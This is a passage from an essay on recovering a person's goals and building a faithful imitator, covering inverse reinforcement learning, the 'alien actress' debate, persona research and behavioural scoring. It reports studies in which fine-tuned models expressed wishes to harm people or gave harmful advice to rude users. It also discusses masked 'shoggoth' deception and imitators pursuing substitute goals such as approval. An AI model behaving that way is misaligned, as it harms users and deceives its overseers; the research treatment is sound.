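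Simplicity can't distinguish R from −R either, because the two explanations differ by only two minus signs. Control engineers routinely write programs that minimise a cost function, and these are no longer than programs that maximise a reward. Such a program doesn't determine whether its number measures what the agent wants or what it wants to avoid.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation, the one people would recognise as Maria's real aims and biases, is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their main argument is that a sensible explanation has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Somebody has to decide how much of each price was a mistake. The answers to such questions don't seem to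 follow from behaviour, since people disagree about them and change their minds.

There is a good objection to the conjecture. If Maria's brain really does work out how to get what she wants, a sensible explanation could be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce her behaviour. Even the indifferent explanation would then have to include her goals to reproduce her policy. One reply is that the sensible explanation also gives a measure of how far each act falls short, which should take extra information unless that measure follows easily from the policy. Neither side has proved its case. But even if the objection succeeds, it rules out only some of the degenerate explanations, and R and −R remain almost equally simple.

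The observer therefore has to make assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and point out that people must share many of them, because they often agree about one another's mistakes. An engineer might assume that when Maria says "I should never have approved that one", she is reporting an error. Her words alone can't establish this, because they are more behaviour, which the anti-rational explanation also predicts.

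### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Practical methods make assumptions about rationality that are at best approximately true of real people. Some errors in these assumptions do little harm. For example, if Maria is noisily rational and the observer misjudges how consistently she follows her preferences, the inferred reward is only a rescaled version of the true one, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows.

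Other errors are more serious. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward is wrong by more than a chosen amount, and concluded that very mild departures can make it very wrong. For example, an observer who underestimates how heavily Maria discounts the future may mistake her impatience for a dislike of long projects.

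*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a more reassuring result for experts whose behaviour fits a reward close to their true one. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour allows, and the loss from a rescaling error grows only with the square of the error, so small errors do little harm. But the result assumes that such a reward exists, which may not be true of a person with systematic biases.

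The method gives no warning when its model of Maria is wrong. It still returns a well-defined reward, which need not be hers (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, 2025). *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to beliefs, since behaviour does not determine what an agent believes about the world either. It therefore looks for the set of actions that an agent might take in a new situation, given its observed behaviour, rather than a single explanation of that behaviour. This goal is more modest, but it could be more useful to a trustee who wants to know the worst that a system might do.

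### Letting the person help

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning models a person and the machine observing her as players in a game. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. If Maria likes coffee at ten, the machine is rewarded when she gets it, so it has no reason to get coffee for itself. Maria can also act to teach the machine. She might spend an hour explaining a routine rejection, which would be a waste of time if she worked alone. The machine can ask questions, and it has some reason to let her switch it off, because her wanting to is evidence that it has misunderstood her.

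This improves on studying old files, which may not cover the cases that matter. But it doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the game assumes that Maria knows her own reward and acts to obtain it. The designers also have to make sure that the machine pursues her reward. Training might instead give it a substitute goal, such as winning her approval, and the machine would behave the same way until the two goals required different actions.

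### A box labelled "utility function"

Another approach is to build the missing assumptions into the model of the person. Two readers argued about this in the comments under Sotala's post on whether AI systems might come to share human concepts. One, a self-described engineer, thought goal inference would be fairly easy with unlimited computing power and perfect data. This reader proposed using about 100 lines of mathematics to define a general reinforcement learning agent with a place for a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. A search would then find the version of the agent that best predicted people.

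The other reader agreed that the search would find an excellent predictor, but doubted that the program's utility function would capture human values. The program could model the person outside the utility function, predict her next act, and use a utility function that gives 1 whenever the act matches the prediction. This is the degenerate reward that turned Armstrong and Mindermann's agent into an imitator.

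The engineer proposed a test in which a system would watch expert Atari players, infer a reward, and train on it. If the inferred reward was close to the game's score, the system could outplay the experts, whereas an ordinary imitator would copy their mistakes. The sceptic expected some improvement over imitation, but not perfect play. With enough data, a reward that counts the players' mistakes as good moves predicts their play better than one that counts them as errors. To avoid learning such a reward, the system has to favour simple rewards even when they fit the data less well. That might work for Atari, where the score is simple, but there is no reason to expect Maria's values to be that simple.

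In response, the engineer suggested training the model of the world first, using data in which nobody acts, and limiting its size to that of the human cortex. The search would then be less likely to confuse the person's beliefs with her goals. The sceptic thought such additions would get complicated, and the engineer eventually conceded that the approach, "if taken all the way", seemed to require reverse engineering the brain.

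### Finding rewards in the brain

Mineault and colleagues list eight ways neuroscience could help AI safety, one of which is inferring loss functions from neural data and behaviour. A loss function measures the errors that learning is meant to reduce. Researchers could train networks on different objectives and see which network's activity most resembles a brain's, or fit a reward function to choices and neural recordings together. They could also trace the circuits that produce reward signals, using Byrnes's theory of a separate steering subsystem to decide roughly where to look.

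Brain data could rule out explanations that behavioural data can't. If a signal in Maria's brain reliably strengthens whatever habits came before it, it is hard to believe that she is trying to minimise that signal. But Byrnes asked Armstrong whether even a perfect model of the brain would be enough to recover a person's goals, and guessed that the answer would be no, unless one also had a function for reading beliefs, preferences and biases off the model.

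That guess seems right. Even a perfect model of Maria's brain would show every mechanism without showing which ones count as her preferences. Suppose a reward signal rises whenever an applicant flatters her, and has made her a little too generous to flatterers. She may wish it had not. Whether her goals include the signal or the wish is a normative question, which better recordings wouldn't answer, though they would describe both more accurately.

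### Superimitation

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, calls the desired result *superimitation*, in which the imitator receives the original's policy and pursues the same goals, "but significantly better". The 2023 forum question about low-resolution uploads applied this idea to brain recordings. Its writer suggested training a large network to predict brain activity, extracting a model of the person's rewards, and having a powerful optimiser pursue them. On this view, there is no need to copy the rest of Maria's mind.

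Any method for reaching the target Kosoy defines would still need an assumption that rules out −R. Armstrong and Mindermann also start with complete knowledge of the policy, and that is not enough to identify the goals. A mistake about the goals also becomes more dangerous as the system's ability increases. An ordinary imitator that was wrong about Maria's goals would still do roughly what she does, but a superimitator would depart from her behavior wherever the goals it had inferred required something else.

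If the method worked, the agent's values would be close to Maria's, but its internal workings could be very different from hers. Wyeth argues, however, that an agent aligned to a person must contain a model of that person. Because the agent would be designed to avoid Maria's mistakes, its behaviour would differ from hers, and the trustees could no longer judge it by how often it agreed with her. If it rejected an application she would have approved, they would need to know her goals to tell whether it had improved on her judgement or misunderstood it.

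The inferred reward would also have to include everything that matters to Maria. A human-like copy of her might refuse, out of habit or disgust, to bribe an official, even if nobody had listed bribery as something to avoid. An agent that shared only her inferred goals would refuse only if those goals gave it a reason to.

### Whether there is a reward function to find

A more basic objection, raised by a commenter on the forum question, is that people may not have a well-defined reward function. The commenter predicted that fitting one to human data anyway would produce monstrous results, because a powerful system would push a poor measure of human preferences to extremes. The commenter preferred exact uploads, which could work out for themselves what to do next.

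Experiments give the objection some support. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) discusses an example from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million.

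If people maximise expected utility, and u(x) is the utility of x million dollars, the first preference implies that

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

and the second implies exactly the reverse. No assignment of utilities to amounts of money can satisfy both. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that real people rarely act as expected utility maximisers.

One reply is to use a better theory of choice, such as one that includes attitudes to risk and so allows a person to give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Such a theory can accommodate Allais's gamblers, but an observer then has to infer more about each person from the same choices. The observer also has to decide whether Maria's caution is something she values or a bias that her successor should correct.

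Armstrong responds by constructing a utility function without assuming that one already exists. As *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* explains, he starts from "partial preferences", which are simple comparisons between two things, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. A procedure sorts these by level, with preferences about preferences above ordinary ones, and combines them from the top down. Armstrong therefore doesn't have to claim that Maria has a reward function hidden in her head. But a different way of combining her preferences could give her successor different goals.

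Researchers can also try to bring the preferences people express closer to those a learning algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) ran studies to test this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. This may be a sensible way to get cleaner data for an ordinary AI assistant, but it is more awkward for a copy of Maria, because the engineers want to learn, among other things, how she chooses when nobody has coached her.

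The last option is to give up on extracting a utility function. A system could instead learn to predict how Maria would answer if someone described a situation and asked her whether things were going well, and then use those predictions to guide its actions. It would need no theory of her goals, but its success would depend entirely on how well it could imitate her.

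## The objection that predicting people is not being like them

A system that predicts how Maria would answer need not think as she does. In his 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky makes this objection about GPTs, the language models behind ChatGPT. He argues that a model trained on human writing won't necessarily end up about as clever as the writers or think roughly as they do.

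### What prediction demands

During its main training, a language model reads the start of a text and gives a probability to every possible next word. It scores well if it gave a high probability to the word that came next. Predicting a text well can take far more ability than writing it did. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, as in "3,233, 53, 61". Whoever made the list picked 53 and 61 and multiplied them. The model reads 3,233 first and has to factor it to predict what follows. Yudkowsky doesn't expect any GPT to manage this with large primes, but training would reward any progress towards it.

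A lot of ordinary text is similar. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how an experiment came out, and a news story depends on what happened that day. An essayist may spend a week on a paragraph that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per word. The model also has to predict which mistakes people will make, while people make them without trying to.

The argument also applies to a single, well-known speaker. Yudkowsky imagines that someone asks you for random made-up words and you easily produce four, the last of which is "mongo". A mind that heard the first three, had read everything you ever posted online, and gave "mongo" a 20 per cent chance could play you very convincingly, but it would be much cleverer than you. Yudkowsky guesses that it would mostly work by inferring who is speaking and what they are thinking, without becoming a copy of the speaker.

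He concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", and that it would be surprising if GPTs came to think as humans do in order to solve it. Commenters disputed the comparison. People don't do the tasks of human life perfectly either, so those tasks also leave room for more than human ability, and a system's ability depends on its design as well as its task. It is still true that human ability isn't enough to predict text perfectly, so training keeps rewarding improvement beyond that level, but this concerns how capable a predictor may become. As one reviewer of the essay pointed out, the conclusion about how GPTs think depends much more on the task being different from a human's than on it being harder.

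### The actress in the bar

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the point about different tasks in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. She has to know them as individuals, just as a language model has to predict each text from its own context rather than produce an average.

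Nobody would expect an actress to become drunk by predicting what Alice, who is drunk, will do. If someone kept adjusting the actress's brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would keep her sober, since being drunk would make her think sloppily and confuse Alice with someone else. She could also act out her prediction of Alice on stage without feeling drunk. Similarly, a model that predicts reports of drug experiences would do worse if its own processing became disordered.

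The obvious reply is that people often predict each other by empathy. To guess what Alice will do when she is angry, you may let yourself feel a little of her anger and notice what you want to do. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, but say this works because you and Alice have the same basic brain structure, so your brain can serve as a template for hers. A language model starts with no such template and has to learn about many different people from scratch. They also think that reasoning well about a complicated event usually means keeping track of several possible outcomes instead of simulating one in detail. They conclude that nobody should expect machines to have states like ours by default, though they don't claim that machines can never have them. Anyone who thinks a system has come to resemble the people it imitates must give a further argument.

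Some of this applies less to Maria's imitator than to a general language model. The actress has to stay sober partly to avoid confusing Alice with Carol, whereas a system trained only on Maria has nobody to confuse her with. But it still has no human brain to use as a template, and the "mongo" example works with only one speaker.

### One sample or one probability

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth calls this the "alien actress" argument and restates it in terms of computation. Running a program that behaves as Maria does, with the same odds of each choice, takes about as much computation as simulating her and gives one sample of what she might do. But to train an imitator on her letters, engineers need to know what probability the imitator assigned to the letter she actually wrote. They can't just compare that letter with a sample, because two long letters hardly ever match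 word for word, even when the same person wrote both.

Suppose that before replying to an applicant, Maria silently makes 20 yes-or-no judgements, such as whether the budget looks honest and whether the timetable allows for the rainy season. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and the letter as a whole depends on all of them. If the program takes a minute to run, it can produce a sample letter in a minute.

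Calculating the exact probability of a particular letter takes much longer. The most direct method is to try all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations of judgements and count those that produce the letter, which takes almost two years. Predicting how a letter will continue is also slow. If the opening depends on ten of the judgements, and only one set of answers produces it, about one random run in 1,024 will produce that opening. Collecting 100 such runs would take about 71 days.

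There may be shortcuts. If each sentence depended on only one judgement, the engineers could calculate 20 separate probabilities and multiply them. Training would favour any shortcut that worked. This worries Wyeth because the network would then have mechanisms for reasoning about Maria that Maria herself doesn't have. He accepts that a very capable optimiser might form inside the network to do this reasoning, but he is less sure that it would have any goal beyond accurate prediction.

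The difference in computation matters much less when the answer is short. If Maria only approves or rejects an application, 100 runs will usually give the odds to within ten percentage points. Training therefore puts much less pressure on an imitator to predict Maria without thinking like her if it only sorts applications than if it writes her letters and reasons at length.

Wyeth calls the argument sound, but he hopes to close the gap with his brain recordings. If the recordings revealed all 20 judgements, only one letter would be possible, and one run would produce it with probability 1. The table shows how the direct method speeds up as the recordings reveal more.

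| Judgements revealed | Combinations left | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | Almost 2 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 17 | 8 | 8 minutes |
| 20 | 1 | 1 minute |

As the recordings get older, the learner moves back up the table, though Wyeth hopes it will have settled into simulating her by then.

This reply works only for a system that imitates one person, or a few people who all agree to wear the equipment. Nobody can record the brain states of the millions of people who wrote the internet's text, so a general language model stays near the top of the table.

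### Whether the actress has to be drunk

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue by Zack Davis, questions the actress comparison. Simplicia, who is hopeful about imitation, asks Doomimir, who expects it to end in disaster, why the same reasoning wouldn't show that a network can predict the answers to arithmetic problems without doing arithmetic. Her example is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers trained small networks on some of these sums, and the networks solved the rest because they had learned a genuine method of adding. Doomimir answers that being drunk would hinder the actress, whereas in arithmetic there is nothing to learn except how to get the answers.

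Predicting whether Maria will reject a budget requires identifying what is wrong with it, so training should give the imitator much of her skill. Her tiredness at the end of a long day is more like drunkenness, because the imitator needs to account for it but would predict worse if tiredness impaired its own reasoning.

It is harder to tell where the imitated person's values end up in the system. Doomimir says that predicting what nice people do isn't the same as being nice, and Simplicia asks why being nice would interfere with predicting. He replies that being nice isn't the best strategy for scoring well in training. A system may model a kind person to work out which answer people want, much as an employee works out what the boss wants, without that model controlling the system.

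Simplicia thinks Doomimir's argument assumes what he needs to prove. An employee has her own goals before she starts thinking about her boss, but an untrained network has none. Simplicia says a language model isn't an agent that owns a model of somebody: "The model is the model." Doomimir accepts this for present systems, but he expects more powerful ones to search for plans, which requires something like a slot for a goal. He is confident that training on human approval won't put the right goal there.

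Simplicia also argues that safety depends on what a system does, so it doesn't matter whether the actress is really drunk as long as she stays in character. That might satisfy Maria's trustees, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who wants a copy of Maria's mind, because systems can behave the same way and work differently inside. In the clock-face research, networks with slightly different designs learned different methods of adding but gave the same answers.

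Doomimir doubts that the actress will stay in character, because a con man may return your five dollars so that you will lend him more. Simplicia wants to separate deliberate deception from ordinary mistakes in generalisation, which engineers can study and correct. She mentions a game-playing system that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand edge of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the system still ran to the right. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to fix this. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted that failure.

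An imitator that relies on the rural clinic's letterhead has the same fault as the coin collector. While Maria is available, engineers can show her invented applications with forged letters and record what she does, which they can't do with the anonymous writers of a web page. So Simplicia's remedy works better for a model of one cooperative person than for a model of many people, but the engineers still have to think of testing forged letters. Davis leaves the wider dispute open, since the doorbell interrupts Doomimir before he can present his evidence.

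### Human concepts and the size of mindspace

Other critics try to supply the further argument that Yudkowsky and Soares ask for. A network that predicts human writing well probably has to represent things like honesty, spite and embarrassment, and later training can draw on those representations when it gives the system something like motives. Yudkowsky and Soares often use a comparison with evolution, but it fails on this point. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that could have become one of their motives, whereas language models do have human concepts. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports, for example, that models already encode emotions before they receive any training as assistants.

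This makes human-like motives more likely, but a system can represent honesty without being honest, just as a good con man understands honesty well and still deceives people.

Some critics also reject the inference that AI will be alien because the space of possible minds is vast. Nearly every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static, but photographs all come from a tiny, highly structured part of that space. Similarly, the minds that engineers could build soon depend on a few learning methods that work and a few very large datasets, most of them human writing. On this view, even the brain and the language model learn in similar ways, mainly by prediction and to a lesser extent from reward.

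The actress argument doesn't depend on the size of mindspace or on how much the two recipes have in common, which is debatable. It is based on the training task, so it would still apply to a network that learned in a fairly brain-like way.

Both replies are about people in general. If they are right, a system trained on human writing will probably end up near the human region, but that region contains both Maria and a treasurer who would steal from her charity. An imitator built on a general language model would benefit from the human concepts it started with. One trained from scratch on Maria, as Wyeth recommends, would lose much of that benefit.

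### The assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accept that a language model is something like an actor or an author. They argue that this is a reason to think of AI assistants as human-like. By learning to predict text, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, from real people to fictional robots. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. They say we can attribute human beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as we can to a character in a novel, but shouldn't attribute them to the model itself.

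The theory explains some odd experimental results. When researchers trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. Somebody who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs is probably malicious, so the training was evidence that the Assistant was that kind of character. The models didn't show this wider change when the prompts in the training data asked for insecure code.

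Marks and colleagues have more trouble explaining mistakes that no person would make, such as when a model that is good at mathematics answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They suggest that the model is portraying a human-like character badly, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water would get it wrong in a character's dialogue. That may be true, but if any inhuman behaviour can count as a bad portrayal, it is hard to say what would refute the theory.

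The actress objection then becomes a dispute over whether the model ever acts for itself. Marks and colleagues describe views ranging from the model as a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off, to the model as something like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. In between, the model might have a simple mechanism for switching characters. If training rewarded the model for keeping users engaged, it might switch to whichever character held a user's attention, even though none of the characters wanted that.

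An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows how hard it is to choose between these views. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. Heads meant the user would ask a question about dice, and tails meant the user would plan to poison a city's water. The model completed the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Before its assistant training, the same model gave the two outcomes about equal chances across 50 versions of the test. So the Assistant's preferences had affected the user's words. A shoggoth might do that, but so might a simulation in which one character's preferences affected other parts of the text. The researchers don't think their observations strongly favour any of the views.

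Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse characters the model can already play, because that is easier than developing a new kind of agent. But they note that networks have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning with no human examples, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without any human-like character. Their theory may therefore hold less well as developers use more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues saw no sign of this during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

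*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested which characters influence the Assistant. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 short stories about human advisers. In 100 of the stories, someone insults the adviser, who then gives subtly harmful advice. When the researchers later tested the model as an ordinary assistant, it gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. After training on harmless stories alone, it gave harmful advice in 0.9 per cent of conversations with rude users.

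The Assistant also learned more from characters who resembled it. The researchers trained another model, Kimi-K2.6, on stories in which helpful characters had one verbal quirk and dismissive characters had another. The Assistant then showed the helpful characters' quirk about 50 per cent of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10 per cent. When the researchers instructed the model to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. These results support the idea that models organise behaviour by character. But *Story Imprinting* acknowledges that they may conflict with the persona selection model, because all the characters were human and the Assistant is an AI. It's also not obvious why writing about a spiteful adviser should be evidence that the writer is spiteful.

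### Maria as one of the characters

If the persona selection model is right, engineers could fine-tune a general model to play Maria instead of the usual Assistant. The result might well be human-like, but much of it would come from other people. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's writing, and describes the view that developers assemble the Assistant from fragments of many speakers. In a Maria assembled this way, as in one built by Gwern's modular scheme, other people's habits would fill the gaps in her records. If the effect in *Story Imprinting* extends to such a character, those habits would come mostly from people like her, so they would be even harder to spot. This is another reason for Wyeth's rule against starting from a large pretrained model.

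The character would also have to stay stable. On an older view of language models as simulators, characters appear and vanish with the text, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests that many of the characters a model can play have no stable profile by which anyone could identify them again. The Assistant is an exception because developers train it so heavily, but it can still drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, during which the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the pattern typical of the Assistant. The Maria character would have far less training. If it drifted in the same way, the most distressed applicants would be the least likely to get Maria's judgement.

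## Testing closeness by behaviour

We can compare the decisions of Maria's imitator with hers, even though we can't inspect it directly for her values. Engineers keep some of her past decisions out of the training data, give the imitator the same choices, and count how often it matches her. Researchers have run similar tests on thousands of people. How close the copies look depends a good deal on how the researchers score them.

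### Accuracy and self-consistency

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-back decisions that the imitator gets right. For answers on a scale, researchers give partial credit for near misses. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, take the average gap between the person's answer and the imitator's, divide it by the length of the scale, and subtract the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the imitator answers 6, the imitator scores 0.83. For comparison, even random answers scored 0.63 in their data.

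People also judge the same case differently at different times. If Maria judged the same applications again two weeks later, she might repeat only 80 per cent of her decisions, and it would be odd to demand more of a copy. *Normalised accuracy* is therefore the imitator's accuracy divided by the person's test-retest consistency. An imitator that matched 68 per cent of Maria's decisions would score 85 per cent.

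This correction can give a crude rule a higher score than an exact copy of the person. Suppose Maria approves nine in ten borderline applications, more or less at random. She will agree with her earlier self 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). An exact copy would agree with her just as often, for a normalised score of 100 per cent. A rule that approves everything would agree with her 90 per cent of the time and score about 110 per cent.

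### Comparing probabilities

*Kullback-Leibler divergence* avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities behind the choices. If Maria takes action a with probability p(a) and the imitator takes it with probability q(a), the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln[p(a) / q(a)]

The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The rule that approves everything now gets the worst possible score, an infinite divergence, because it gives zero probability to rejections that Maria sometimes makes.

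Engineers can't calculate the divergence directly, because Maria's records show only what she chose. Instead, they average −ln q over those choices. On average, this *negative log-likelihood* equals the divergence plus a fixed amount due to her own unpredictability. That amount is 0.33 nats for the borderline applications, so even an exact copy would score about 0.33.

Even a small divergence can allow a disastrous act. Suppose Maria would never forge a trustee's signature. Her imitator forges one with probability δ at each decision, and otherwise chooses exactly as she does. Then q(a) = (1 − δ)p(a) for every action a that Maria might take, and the divergence is −ln(1 − δ), which is almost exactly δ when δ is small. A divergence of 0.001 nats per decision allows a forgery about once in 1,000 decisions. At 400 applications a year, the imitator would make 1,000 decisions in two and a half years,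 and the chance of at least one forgery in that time is about 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 per cent.

The score does not depend on what the extra act is, so an imitator that occasionally misspelled the charity's name would score the same. Swapping p and q would help in principle, since D(q‖p) is infinite if the imitator ever does something Maria never would. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) uses this order and shows that the imitator's loss of reward is at most proportional to the square root of the divergence. But calculating D(q‖p) requires knowing Maria's probability of doing things she has never done.

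Direct testing for rare acts is slow. To be 95 per cent confident that forgeries happen less than once in 1,000 decisions, the trustees would need to watch about 3,000 decisions, or seven and a half years of applications, without seeing a forgery. Such long testing times are one reason some researchers look for mathematical guarantees instead.

### How copying errors compound

These scores measure each decision separately, in situations that Maria herself reached. Once the imitator is in charge, its decisions affect the situations it faces next. If it overspends in March, it has to get through April with no reserve. Because Maria always kept a reserve, her records contain no example of what to do without one, so the imitator is more likely to make another mistake.

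Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose the imitator departs from the original with probability ε in the situations the original meets, and a bad step adds at most 1 to the total loss. Over T steps, the imitator's expected loss can exceed the original's by as much as T²ε. This is because the chance of a mistake is at most about Tε, and after the first one the imitator may do badly at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. If mistakes didn't affect later situations, the extra loss would be only about Tε.

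Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote an exact formula for one such case, in which the learner predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. It learned from correct sequences, but in use it has to rely on its own previous answer. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / 4ε + 1/2

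A learner with an error rate of 1 per cent would make one mistake in 100 steps if it always saw the correct previous answer, but it makes about 29 when it relies on its own answers.

Their remedy is to let the imitator act, collect the situations it reaches, and ask the expert what she would have done in them. The engineers add her answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat. The extra loss grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong act can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If Maria could rebuild the reserve in a month, u is small, but it may not be if the imitator has sent the money to a swindler. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, methods that query the expert do no better than plain behaviour cloning.

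According to later theory, an imitator's errors compound faster in some tasks than in others. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that when situations and actions are discrete, errors grow at most quadratically with the length of the task, and a different training loss can remove the dependence on length altogether. In continuous control, such as steering a robot arm, errors can grow exponentially, and changing the learning procedure alone can't prevent it. Approving applications is a discrete task, and most applications arrive regardless of the imitator's earlier decisions, so compounding may be mild there. A copy with a simulated body, like the embodied twins of Mineault and colleagues, would be more exposed to compounding errors.

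### Centaur

The largest behavioural test so far concerns people in general. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) turned 160 psychology experiments into a text dataset, Psych-101, which holds about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. The researchers then built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict those choices. The fine-tuning added parameters equal to 0.15 per cent of the original model.

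Centaur was trained on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested on the rest. For each prediction, its input was the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. The table gives average negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better. The specialised models come from cognitive science, and each covers one kind of experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised model |
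|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options, not seen in training | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to what the person did, compared with 56 per cent for Llama. In the experiments that had a specialised model, Centaur beat that model in all but one.

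The transfer tests in the lower rows are a strength, though some are closer to the training data than others. The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the same choices. The three-option task was new, but Centaur had trained on similar games with two options and with more than three. Logical reasoning was further from the training data. Centaur still beat Llama there, but its score of 1.65 means it typically assigned a probability of only about 19 per cent to the answer people gave.

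Centaur also learned little about how people differ. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 neglects information about individual differences, such as age and personality, so Centaur has to infer what a participant is like from the choices they have already made in the session.

### Letting the model run on its own

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than it looks when the model can see all the earlier ones. Suppose Maria funded a clinic for ten years and then refused it for five. A system that always predicts she will repeat the previous year's decision is right in 13 of the last 14 years. If the system made the decisions itself, starting from her first approval, it would keep repeating that approval and never stop funding the clinic.

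Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues tested Centaur for this weakness in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025). In one task, a player chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. After 50 rounds the odds swap without warning. People usually switch within several rounds. Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it switched only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. However, the choices it had to predict came from a simple learning model, not from people.

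Centaur had been trained on human data from another of the tasks. In this task, people explore more when they know they have six choices ahead of them than when they have one, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Namazova and colleagues found no such effect when Centaur made all the choices itself. Binz and colleagues had run the same task this way and reported success: Centaur's average reward was 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and it showed a similar amount of deliberate exploration. The teams summarised the play differently, and similar average rewards can come from quite different sequences of choices, but the findings on exploration are harder to reconcile. In a card-sorting test that Centaur hadn't trained on, it made many more errors than people do, often by sticking to a rule after the rule had changed.

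Other critics found that Centaur recalled far more digits than people can and gave superhuman reaction times, according to a news article in *Science* (2025). This is an example of the actress objection, since the model has to predict human limits that it doesn't have.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, and that such a model would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur predicted people's choices in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy, but an artificial agent's with only 35 per cent. However, they hadn't trained it on the agent's choices, so the result doesn't show that it would have failed to learn them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test based only on outputs can rate a cognitive system and a non-cognitive one as equal, and recommends judging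 the mechanism as well. Binz and colleagues attempted this by comparing Centaur with brain scans.

### Agents built from interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to imitate particular people with a language model. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, about topics from their childhood to their views on current issues. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments, then repeated these measures two weeks later. The model was given each person's interview transcript and asked to answer questions as that person would.

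The early version of this work became known for a figure of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes and circumstances. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this figure is normalised, so it isn't the share of answers the agents got right. Park and colleagues have since revised their paper, using the newer Claude Opus 5.5, and now give raw figures. Agents given the interview matched 69.4 per cent of answers, and agents given both the interview and survey answers matched 72.8 per cent. The participants themselves repeated 79.5 per cent of their answers after two weeks.

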